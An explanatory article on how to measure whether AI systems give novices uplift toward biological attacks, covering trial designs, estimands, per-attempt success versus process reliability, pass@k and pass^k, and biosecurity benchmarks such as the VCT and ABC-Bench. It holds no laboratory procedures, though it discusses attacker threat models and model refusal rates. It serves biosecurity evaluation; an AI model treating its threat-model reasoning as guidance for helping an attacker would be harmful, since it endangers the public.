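# How to measure AI uplift for biological attacks: success per attempt and reliability of the process

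## What uplift means and why one success differs from a reliable process

AI uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by access to an AI system. Researchers measure it against a stated comparison, usually people who attempt the same task with only the internet. The concern in biosecurity is that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, could help people without scientific training do biological work that used to need an expert, including work that could serve an attack. Under several AI developers' safety rules, the release of a model depends partly on whether it would give such people a material advantage. Whether models do so is still an open question, because they score well on tests of biological knowledge, but the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found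 no significant uplift on its main outcome.

### A comparison between people

Organisations define "uplift" differently, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several of the definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance that comes from AI access. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which does not involve human performance. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* limits uplift to harmful tasks and compares AI with "existing tools such as internet search". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines uplift as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability over what public tools alone allow.

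Apart from OpenAI's usage, these definitions treat uplift as the difference between the results similar people get when they attempt a task with an AI system and without it. That difference can be zero or negative, since a model that confidently gives a wrong instruction may leave its user worse off than a search engine would have.

A model's test score does not measure uplift, because it leaves out the person using the model. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions on a biology test correctly. Access to the model adds little if people would have found the same answers with a search engine. It also adds little if people cannot act on the answers. Hong and colleagues suggest this might happen partly because experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when a reply is wrong. The evaluation organisation METR (2026)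 makes the same point more generally, describing the result of a human trial as the combined effect of what the model can do at its best and how well the participants use it.

Most tests put each question to the model once. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that such tests could understate what people achieve with AI as easily as overstate it, because a person can talk to several models for hours, compare their replies and revise a plan as it develops.

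### Benchmarks, written plans and laboratory work

Evidence on uplift comes from three kinds of study. The quickest to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that researchers give to a model, scoring its responses against known answers. They can rerun it on every new model. No human user takes part, so the score measures the model's ability and is at most a clue to uplift. Benchmark questions can also be used in a human trial, as Zhang and colleagues did by having some people answer them with AI and others without.

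In a plan-writing trial, participants describe on paper how they would carry out a task, and experts grade the plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such trials in which people had up to two days to write. One group used the internet, and the other also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders scored each plan against a detailed rubric and counted its critical failures, meaning errors that would make the whole attempt fail. Such a trial shows how people use a model over a long piece of work, but it cannot show whether they could carry out their plans.

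In a wet-lab trial, participants do physical laboratory work and researchers examine what they produce. This tests manual skill and practical judgement, which written answers leave out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, uses the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical skill, to separate it from a gain in knowledge. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, and researchers have completed few of them.

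The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, uses "controlled trial" for any study that compares people using AI with people using other tools, whether they work on a computer or in a laboratory. The term covers both plan-writing trials and wet-lab trials.

### Who is compared with whom

In a trial, the treatment group has access to AI and the control group does not. The control group's results show what the treatment group would probably have achieved without AI. The control group normally has internet access, because a real actor would have it too. Anthropic calls the internet the "most easily accessible alternative", and an AI system provides uplift only if it improves on that alternative.

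Keeping AI away from the control group has become harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, warns that search engines now include AI in their results and that participants may use commercial chatbots after hours. If the control group gets this help, the two groups become more alike, and the trial will tend to understate the uplift.

Some evaluators compare a model with another model instead of with the internet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which one group of novices used an early version of a model named Beam and the other used Kimi K3. This design can show a developer what releasing Beam would add to a world that already has Kimi K3, but it doesn't measure how far either model improves on a search engine. If both models gave equally large uplift over the internet, the trial would show no difference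 between them. Readers therefore need to know what the comparison was to interpret an uplift figure.

Randomization means that chance decides who joins which group. If participants could choose, the most confident users of technology might pick the AI group and then do better for reasons unrelated to the AI. The glossary in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the intervention rather than to existing differences between the groups. This works well only when the groups are large. The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each group, so few that one gifted participant can skew the result. Zhang and colleagues instead had ten of their participants alternate between working with and without AI, so that the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions.

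Most trials recruit novices, broadly people with little or no practical experience of the work under study, but each research team sets its own limits. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in certain laboratory techniques. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their background and recruited some from subjects such as English and philosophy. For the biology part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college-level course and excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree. A philosophy graduate who never took a biology course would count as a novice for Zhang and colleagues but be ineligible for that part of the study by Gupta and colleagues. Two trials of "novice uplift" may therefore involve rather different people, and neither measures how much AI helps a trained biologist. METR expects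 trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and partly because success in original research is harder to define.

### One good loaf and a bakery's order

A home baker whose bread turns out well one time in ten can still get a good loaf by baking until one succeeds and throwing the rest away. If she has flour for ten loaves and each bake is independent of the others, she has about a 65% chance of at least one good loaf. A bakery with an order for ten loaves needs every loaf to be good. At the home baker's success rate, that would happen about once in ten billion orders.

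Suppose the home baker starts using an AI system and now succeeds two times in ten. Her chance of getting at least one good loaf from ten tries rises from 65% to 89%. Her chance of baking ten good loaves in a row also rises, but only to about one in ten million, which is still far too low for a bakery. Now suppose a professional who already succeeds nine times in ten uses the same system and improves to 99 times in 100. The professional's chance of getting at least one good loaf from ten tries barely changes, because it was already almost 100%, but the chance that all ten are good rises from 35% to 90%.

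An attempt is one complete try at a task, from the start to a result that can be scored. Per-attempt success is the probability that a single attempt meets the success criterion, which was one in ten for the home baker before she had help. Success within a budget is the probability of at least one success in a fixed number of attempts or a fixed time, and it matters most to someone who wants one loaf. Process reliability is the probability that the same person or team succeeds every time over a stated number of repeats, which is what the bakery needs. Repeatability is how closely the results agree when the same person repeats the task under the same conditions. It can be high even when every attempt fails, as when all of a baker's loaves are equally flat.

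In a trial with many participants, a single attempt from each person cannot show whether any of them has a reliable process. Suppose ten people each bake one loaf and only one loaf is good. Among other explanations, each person could have had a one-in-ten chance, or one person could be able to succeed every time while the other nine would always fail. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to watch the same people repeat the task.

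The word "reliable" can obscure this difference. According to Gupta and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks largely focus on whether a model would enable non-experts to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Gupta and colleagues' own criterion for reliability is success "across users with a given frequency", which concerns how many people succeed. A high frequency would be worrying, but it would not establish that any one user could succeed again.

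### What the threat model requires

Which measure matters depends on the threat model, which describes who the actor is, what they want to do and what resources they have. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the meaning of uplift should follow from an explicit threat model. In their example of a lone actor with little skill, the outcome might be pass or fail after a set time. They propose measuring how much of a harmless substitute a participant makes when the threat model involves an actor who needs a certain amount of a product.

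In some threat models, the actor needs to succeed only once. The actor can retry after each failure and stop after succeeding, so the important quantity is the chance of success within a budget, and the threat model should specify the size of that budget. Because persistence matters in these cases, Romero-Severson and colleagues use it to set the size of a trial. If a determined actor has only a 1% chance of giving up after a recent failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, because one success in a hundred tries would still matter to such an actor. Other threat models involve work that someone must repeat or scale up. A single success achieves little in those cases, so process reliability is the better guide.

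The wrong measure can understate or overstate the risk. An evaluator who looks only at long runs of success may see almost no uplift, even when AI has greatly raised the chance of a single success, which is all the threat model requires. An evaluator who reports only that AI doubled the success rate may cause alarm about a process that would still fail nearly every time someone tried to repeat it.

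### Why every study measures a stand-in

No study can measure the dangerous task directly, because researchers are not allowed to ask volunteers to carry it out. Successful biological attacks are also exceedingly rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, and attacks enabled by AI have not happened, so there is no record of outcomes to check a benchmark or trial against.

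Researchers therefore use a surrogate task in the laboratory, which is a harmless task that needs skills similar to those of a dangerous one. Romero-Severson and colleagues' first requirement is safety. The materials must be harmless, and a participant's likely mistakes must not create a hazard. They also want the task to represent something that the actor in the threat model would plausibly do, with equipment that actor would plausibly have. These aims can conflict, because every simplification that makes a task safer or easier to score may also make it less like the original. Hong and colleagues, for example, provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, and they caution that success on those tasks does not show that a participant could complete a whole project alone.

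The participants are also stand-ins for real attackers. A volunteer paid by the hour to attend scheduled sessions may not persist as a determined actor would, and may have had little practice in getting useful answers from a model. METR says trials may understate the real effect because many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, but it regards the direction of the error as unknown.

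## Choosing the quantity to estimate

After choosing a threat model and a surrogate task, an evaluator must decide which quantity the study should estimate. Suppose access to AI raises a novice's chance of success per attempt at a process from 5% to 10%. Depending on the quantity the evaluator picks, this improvement multiplies the chance of success by 1.2 or by 8.

### Three formulas

Let p stand for per-attempt success. Suppose for now that p is the same for everyone and never changes, and that attempts are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. Then:

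- the chance of success in one attempt is p;
- the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because each attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n;
- the chance of success in all k repeats is p^k, which is p multiplied by itself k times.

Researchers who test AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) call the second quantity pass@k and the third pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of conversations between agents and simulated users, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent has to be right consistently.

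With p at 5% without AI and 10% with it, the formulas give these results:

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 40% | 65% | 1.6 | 25 points |
| At least one success in 30 attempts | 79% | 96% | 1.2 | 17 points |
| Three successes out of three | 0.0125% | 0.1% | 8 | 0.09 points |

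The risk ratio falls as the budget of attempts grows, because most people without AI eventually succeed if they keep trying, which leaves less room for AI to improve their chances. Requiring repeated success raises the ratio. If AI doubles p, it multiplies the chance of k successes in k attempts, p^k, by 2^k. For ten successes in ten attempts, the ratio is 1,024, although such a run remains almost impossible even with AI.

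### Risk ratio and risk difference

The terms "risk ratio" and "risk difference" come from medicine, where "risk" means the probability of any outcome, good or bad. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. In the example, requiring three successes out of three gives the largest ratio and the smallest difference. Among 1,000 people, AI would lead to about 250 more succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only about one more succeeding three times out of three. The risk difference for at least one success also depends on the number of attempts allowed. It peaks at about 26 percentage points with 13 attempts, then shrinks because by then most people succeed without AI.

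A risk ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline, which is the success rate of people who do not have AI. A risk ratio of 2 could describe a rise from one in a million to two in a million, or from 45% to 90%. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group did better than the control group by 13.6 percentage points on one laboratory task and by 3.8 points on another, though neither difference was statistically significant. The first task had the smaller risk ratio, 1.25 compared with 1.58, because about 55% of the control group succeeded at it, compared with fewer than 7% at the second. A reader who has only the difference and the ratio can calculate the control group's rate by dividing the difference by the ratio minus one.

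The same trial's pooled analysis estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval (the range with a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the statistical model) from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues take the upper end as evidence that average uplift is likely modest. But a ratio of 2.62 would raise someone's chance of success from 5% to 13%, or from 35% to 92%, and few people would call the second change modest. Safety thresholds stated as multiples have the same weakness, because the absolute change they allow depends on the baseline.

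Risk analysis is another reason to estimate the risk difference. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) pairs each misuse scenario with a version in which the actor also has AI, and multiplies each version's probability by the harm that would follow. If the harm is the same in both versions, the added risk equals the risk difference multiplied by the harm. An evaluator cannot calculate the added risk from the ratio alone. Walsh also points out that it is hard to judge whether an increase in risk is acceptable without knowing its size.

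Ratios may carry over better than differences from one setting to another. When Hong and colleagues planned their trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the main sequence of tasks, a ratio of 2.1 and a difference of 21.6 points. Only 6.6% of the control group completed it. If AI had still multiplied the success rate by 2.1, about 14% of the AI group would have completed it, and the difference would have shrunk to under 8 points. However, AI may not multiply success by a constant factor, and it cannot double a rate that is already above 50%. It is safest to report the success rate in each group, so that readers can calculate both measures.

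### Differences between people and chance within a person

So far we have assumed that everyone has the same p, which is rarely true of real people. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of success per attempt and all try once, about five succeed. If they each make ten attempts, about 40 succeed at least once. If they each make three attempts, probably none succeeds all three times.

Another group of 100 people might contain five who always succeed and 95 who never do. If everyone tries once, five succeed. If everyone tries ten times, the same five succeed every time. As with the ten people who each baked one loaf, we can't tell these groups apart if each person makes only one attempt.

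The same uncertainty applies to what AI does. A trial in which success in one attempt rises from 5% to 10% is consistent with AI giving everyone slightly better odds. It is also consistent with AI turning five more people in every hundred into reliable performers. The expected number of successful people in each group of 100 would be:

| Measure | Everyone's p rises from 5% to 10% | People who always succeed rise from 5 to 10 |
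|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 40 to 65 | 5 to 10 |
| Three successes out of three | 0.01 to 0.1 | 5 to 10 |

Most real groups would fall somewhere between these extreme cases. But whenever people differ in p, using their average p in the formulas overstates success within a budget and understates process reliability.

Tests of AI agents show how large this error can be, with differences between tasks standing in for differences between people. In *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tested whether agents could reproduce published research results, one agent succeeded in 22% of single attempts at the hardest level. Based on the cube of that average, it should have succeeded in all three of three attempts on about 1% of tasks, but it did so on 9%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that a newer agent succeeded in all three attempts on 31%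 of one set of tasks. If every task had been equally hard, an agent with that result would have succeeded at least once in three attempts on about 97% of them. The actual figure was 54%, because the agent tended to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) therefore calculate each measure separately for every task before averaging. They compared an AI model before and after further training on business tasks. The trained model was clearly better with one attempt per task, but its advantage was no longer statistically significant with five attempts and almost disappeared with 20. They attribute this to training mostly raising the chance of success on tasks the model could already solve sometimes. AI might similarly make capable novices more consistent without enabling anyone new to succeed,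 but an experiment on software cannot show that it does.

Differences between people also limit how much researchers can learn from repeated attempts by the same people. Milletarì and Kundu's formula for the variance of an average success rate, adapted to people, is (τ² + w/N) / M. M is the number of people, N is the number of attempts each person makes, τ² is the variance of p between people, and w is the average of p(1 − p), which captures chance within a person. In the group where everyone has p = 5%, τ² is zero and w is 0.0475. In the group with five reliable people, τ² is 0.0475 and w is zero. With one attempt each, the standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) is 2.2 percentage points for both groups. Ten attempts each would cut it to 0.7 points in the first group but leave it at 2.2 points in the second, where only recruiting more people would reduce it.

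An analyst who ignores which attempts belong to which task will report too much precision. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each and got a standard error of 0.073 when they accounted for this grouping. When they treated all 400 attempts as independent, they got 0.025, about a third of the correct figure.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people differ in this way. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from their five tasks, statistical models that gave each participant an individual skill level predicted the results better than models that did not. The study design may explain part of this difference, since participants had to pass some tasks before they could begin others. The result also concerns success across different tasks, so it does not establish that a person who succeeded at one task could repeat it.

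### The estimand framework

The claim that "AI doubled the success rate" leaves out who tried, how many times they tried and what happened to those who gave up. Statisticians who plan drug trials address this problem by writing down an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The main guidance is *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which the US Food and Drug Administration adopted from an international council. It distinguishes the estimand from the estimator (the method of calculation) and the estimate (the resulting number). It also recommends settling the estimand first, so that the data planners happen to collect do not determine the question.

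An estimand for an uplift study has five parts: the population, the comparison between people with and without AI, the outcome for each person, the handling of dropouts and similar events, and the summary measure that compares the groups.

Dropouts need the most explanation. The guidance uses the term "intercurrent event" for something that happens after a trial begins and changes what a result means or whether there is a result at all. In an uplift trial, someone in the AI group might stop using the model, someone in the control group might consult a chatbot at home, and people in either group might give up. The FDA describes five strategies for such events:

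- A treatment policy strategy uses each person's result regardless of the event, so someone who ignores the AI still counts in the AI group.
- A composite strategy builds the event into the outcome, for example by scoring anyone who gives up as a failure.
- A hypothetical strategy asks what would have happened without the event, for example if everyone had kept going.
- A while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event.
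- A principal stratum strategy limits the question to a certain kind of person, such as those who would persist whether or not they had AI.

These strategies estimate different quantities and can give different numbers. Suppose 100 people join a group, 20 give up before their first attempt, and 32 of the other 80 succeed. The success rate is 32% if the analyst scores the 20 as failures. Under a hypothetical strategy, it is 40% if the analyst assumes that the 20 would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 80. The higher figure may suit a threat model with a very determined actor, but the analyst can't check the assumption behind it with the study's data.

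Hong and colleagues wrote their estimands in this format and chose a treatment policy strategy for their main outcome. The choice affected the result for one of the individual tasks. The AI group's advantage on that task was 13.6 points among all 153 participants, just short of statistical significance, and a significant 17.2 points among the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The larger figure is harder to interpret because access to AI might affect who keeps attending. The FDA warns that comparing subsets of people by what they did during a trial mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between the people.

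Missing data are a separate problem, which the statistical analysis has to handle. For example, if a laboratory loses someone's sample, the person had a result that the researchers failed to record. Doctors in a drug trial can often follow a patient who has stopped taking the medicine, but a novice who leaves a laboratory study has usually also stopped attempting the task. The estimand should state how to count that person.

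*Defining Clinical Trial Estimands*, a guide from a working group on psychiatric drug trials, starts from the people who will use a result and the decision they face. An AI developer worried about an actor who needs one success could ask how many more novices would succeed within six weeks if they had its model. If the worry is an actor who must repeat the work, the developer needs to know how many more novices would acquire a process that they could rely on. For an invented study, the two estimands might read as follows:

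| Part | Success within a budget | Process reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with no more than two weeks of laboratory experience | The same |
| Comparison | A named AI system plus the internet, against the internet without AI, with the same laboratory and working hours | The same, with AI available throughout practice and testing |
| Outcome | At least one success in up to ten attempts at the surrogate task within six weeks | Success in all three scored repeats of the surrogate task, after four weeks of practice |
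| Dropouts and similar events | Anyone who leaves without a success counts as a failure; use or non-use of AI does not change a person's group | Anyone who does not finish all three repeats counts as not having a reliable process; use or non-use of AI does not change a person's group |
| Summary measure | Difference between the percentages of people who succeed, with both percentages reported | Difference between the percentages of people who succeed in all three repeats, with both percentages reported |

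The process reliability estimand covers everyone who joined the study, including people who never succeeded during practice. Testing only those who had already succeeded once would be cheaper, but it could make AI appear to reduce reliability when it had increased it. Suppose five people in the control group succeed during practice, and four of them (80%) can then succeed three times out of three. In an AI group of the same size, ten people succeed during practice, and five of them (50%) can do the same. The AI group has one more reliable person, but a lower rate of reliability among those who succeeded during practice, because AI also helped some weaker participants to a first success.

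### Choices to fix before the first attempt

Some details of an estimand that look like practical arrangements can change the result as much as the choice of formula. An evaluator who chooses them after seeing the data may favour the version with the most striking result, even without intending to.

Success per attempt depends on what counts as an attempt. A task in the trial by Hong and colleagues required three consecutive satisfactory rounds of the same procedure. If a person had an 80% chance of passing each round, the success rate would be 80% if each round counted as an attempt and 51% if the full set did. Evaluators also need a rule for abandoned attempts. Someone who starts ten times, gives up four times and succeeds once has a success rate of one in ten, or one in six if the evaluator ignores the abandoned attempts. AI could affect how many attempts are abandoned by helping people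 notice early that one has gone wrong.

The budget can be a number of attempts or an amount of time, and only a time budget captures gains in speed. Suppose AI leaves the success rate per attempt at 5% but halves the time each attempt takes, so people can make 20 attempts in the time they used to need for ten. Their chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 64%, almost the same gain as from doubling the success rate per attempt. A study that limited participants to ten attempts would find no uplift. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts within a fixed period, so their success rates are for a time budget. On the task where AI seemed to help most, successful participants in the AI group needed a median of three attempts, against four in the control group.

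Evaluators also need a rule for who may retry. To measure success within a budget, they can let participants stop once they succeed. To measure the reliability of the process, they have to ask successful participants to repeat it, and they cannot let anyone replace a failed repeat with a new one. If participants decide for themselves when to retry or which task to work on, the results combine the effects of those choices with the effect of AI on their skill. Hong and colleagues name this as a limitation, since their participants could choose among the tasks open to them.

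Rules sometimes have to change during a study. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task because the supplies they had given participants made the original unrealistic. They did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not choose a threshold to favour either group.

The last choice is whether to count learning between attempts as part of the effect. People usually improve with practice, but the formulas assume that p stays constant. Suppose AI does nothing for a person's first attempt, which still has a 5% chance of success, but helps the person learn from mistakes so that the chance rises by one percentage point after each failure. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would then be 63%, compared with 40% for someone who learned nothing. A study that scored only first attempts would find no effect. For an actor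 with time to practise, the estimand should include learning, so the AI group needs access from the start and both groups need the same opportunity to practise. The evaluator also has to decide whether participants keep the AI during the final scored repeats, which measures what they can do with its help, or lose it, which measures the skill they have acquired.

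## Designing benchmarks that show accuracy and consistency

An evaluator can put the same benchmark questions to a model ten or a hundred times and count how often it gets each one right. Benchmarks are therefore an easy way to measure consistency as well as accuracy, although evaluators usually report a single average as the main result.

### Questions and expert baselines

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work with viruses. It comes from SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation that tests new models, sometimes before their release. Many of the questions are about troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed. The test includes them because, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, exam-style questions show whether a model can recall facts, but successful laboratory work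 also depends on troubleshooting. The test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses and leaves out overtly hazardous material.

A benchmark will show little about what AI adds if people can find the answers with a search engine. Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the VCT's writers aimed for questions whose answers are not on the internet. The questions should also stay off the internet. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of them. Public questions may also have been in a model's training data. Private questions avoid this problem, but outsiders have less chance to check their quality.

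Most biosecurity benchmarks also need an expert baseline, the score that qualified people get on the same questions. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialities. The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their own colleagues. These conditions matter because an expert with a whole day might score higher.

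Experts often answer only some of the questions, so a fair comparison uses the model's score on the same subset. The comparison can still be misleading when the subset is small. On another SecureBio test, the only expert who outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions.

An expert baseline shows how hard a test is, but it doesn't measure uplift.

A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the VCT when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore every expert in SecureBio's tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of about 54% for the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

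### How the scoring rule affects the score

The VCT's strict scoring helps explain why a model that outperforms every expert scores only 52%. Each question lists several statements, and the model has to select all the true ones. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Someone guessing at random would get a question with five statements right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% for a multiple-choice question with four options. A model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get 59% of five-statement questions right and 35% of ten-statement questions.

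Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second measure for tests of this kind, the number of selections a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct answer. This measure distinguishes a near miss from a wild guess. Neither measure is always better, because a near miss might be almost as useful as a correct answer in some laboratory work and useless in other work.

Open-ended questions remove the hints that a list of options provides. SecureBio's World Class Biology test has 96 questions that require written answers, which graders score with a rubric listing the points an answer must include and the points it must not. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Rubrics let graders credit a useful explanation that no multiple-choice question would capture, but someone has to check each answer against the rubric.

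Many evaluators use another AI model as the grader because experts are slow and expensive. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this at RAND in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They concluded that their grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study and that rubrics worked poorly for things like the order of steps.

An erratic grader also makes a consistent model look erratic. If a model answers every question correctly on all five attempts, but the grader accepts a correct answer only 95% of the time, the model will appear to succeed on all five attempts for only 77% of questions. Evaluators can measure this error by having the grader mark the same answers repeatedly and comparing its marks with an expert's.

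### Testing agents on whole tasks

An agent can search the web, run code and check its own work, so a question-and-answer test may miss much of what it can do. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) built *ABC-Bench* to test agents on three biological tasks with up to ten variants each. In two of the tasks the agent produces a design on a computer, and in the third it writes code for a laboratory robot. A program checks the agent's finished work against fixed criteria. This removes the need for a human or AI grader but limits the benchmark to work that a program can check.

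The experts who took ABC-Bench had a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and could program. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Nine to 13 experts contributed scores for each task, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested did better than the median expert on all three tasks. The experts' difficulty was partly with programming, and Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation before scoring the experts' work. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 make the same kind of slip. If a model loses marks for such slips, the comparison understates the model's lead.

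Developers train models to refuse some biological requests, so an evaluator should report the refusal rate and the score both with and without refusals. If a model refuses half the questions and answers the rest perfectly, it scores 100% when refusals are excluded and 50% when they count as failures. The 100% is closer to the model's capability, although the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the others, and the 50% is closer to what an ordinary user would get. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of their averages. On one ABC-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score in all ten runs but refused more than half of the samples.

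Classifying refusals takes judgement as well. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

### What one average score hides

Suppose a model scores 60% on a benchmark of 100 questions. It might answer the same 60 questions correctly every time and always fail the other 40. Or it might have a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, so that a different set of about 60 comes out right in each run. A third model might always answer 40 questions correctly, never answer 20, and get the remaining 40 right half the time. With five runs per question, the three models would have these results:

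| Pattern behind the 60% average | At least one correct answer in five | Five correct answers in five |
|---|---|---|
| The same 60 questions right every time | 60% | 60% |
| Every question right 60% of the time | 99% | 8% |
| 40 always right, 40 right half the time, 20 never right | 79% | 41% |

Asking the first model again doesn't help, because it gets the same questions wrong every time. A user who keeps asking the second model will almost certainly see the correct answer at some point, but will usually see wrong answers too.

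Most practical projects need correct answers to several questions. If a project depends on five questions drawn at random from the benchmark, each of these two models has only a 7% or 8% chance of getting all five right in one pass. If someone repeats each project, the first model will succeed every time on a few and fail every time on the rest, whereas the second could succeed on any project but will rarely succeed twice in a row.

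### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

The last two columns of the table are pass@5 and pass^5. Pass@k comes from research on models that write code, where someone can ask for ten versions of a program, run automatic tests and keep the one that works.

To estimate pass@k and pass^k, an evaluator runs each question more than k times. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and is right in six. There are 120 ways to choose three of those ten runs. In 20 of them all three runs are correct, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. In 116 of them at least one run is correct, so the estimate of pass@3 is 97%. In general, with c correct answers in n runs, and with C(a, b) standing for the number of ways to choose b things from a:

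- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Cubing the observed 60% would have given 22% for pass^3, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its cube. The evaluator repeats the calculation for every question and then averages the results, as in Milletarì and Kundu's method.

Pass@k can exaggerate what a person gains from retrying, because it assumes that the person can pick out the correct answer. A programmer can check code by running it, but a novice in biology may have no quick way to check an answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who said they were 100% confident in an answer were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it.

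A user who can't recognise the correct answer might choose the most common one. If a model is right 60% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, the majority of five answers will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single answer. An evaluator can report the accuracy of the majority answer alongside pass@k to show what a user could gain without being able to check the answers.

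The threat model should determine the value of k. Pass@20 suits an actor who could check 20 suggestions, and pass^5 suits one who needs the same advice to be right on five occasions. The number of runs limits what either estimate can establish. A model with only a 74% chance of a perfect run would produce ten perfect runs out of ten about one time in 20, and would have a 22% chance of five further perfect runs in a row.

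### Repeated runs in biosecurity benchmarks

Biosecurity evaluators already collect much of the data they would need. SecureBio runs the VCT at least ten times on each model, and Liu and colleagues ran every ABC-Bench task ten times. Both present the mean as their main result, which cannot distinguish the patterns in the table unless the score is perfect. On the robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview were right in all ten runs, so their averages also show that they were consistent across those runs.

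The margin of error can also indicate how consistently a model answers the same questions. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. If this margin is a standard error over ten runs, it suggests that the model mostly got the same questions right each time, because a model with a 52% chance of answering each of the 322 questions correctly would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. With a standard error of 0.3 points, the model would be right in both of two runs on about 49% of questions, and in at least one of the two on about 55%. With a 52% chance on every question, those figures would be 27% and 77%. This is only an inference from a rounded number, and evaluators could show the model's consistency directly by publishing the number of correct runs for each question.

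This small margin does not include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. With a fresh set of 322 questions of the same kind, the standard error would be nearly three points, no matter how many times the evaluator ran each question.

RAND examined consistency more directly in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents built on seven models. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked to name suitable software for a stated function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most of the agents could not operate the software with "perfect consistency", and many failures came from mistakes in handling data. Reliability also depended on the biological example in the task, so an agent's results on one example are weak evidence of how it will do on another, even when the steps look the same.

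Results can also change from day to day. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that tests which biological requests a model refuses. Most models' results were steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. This was a change in refusals, not knowledge, but it would still affect users, and an evaluator who made all ten runs in one afternoon would miss it.

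### Benchmark questions in the hands of novices

Repeated runs measure how consistent a model is when an evaluator asks the questions. Zhang and colleagues tested what novices could do with the same questions. They gave eight sets of biology tasks to 57 people and compared those who had AI with those who had only the internet.

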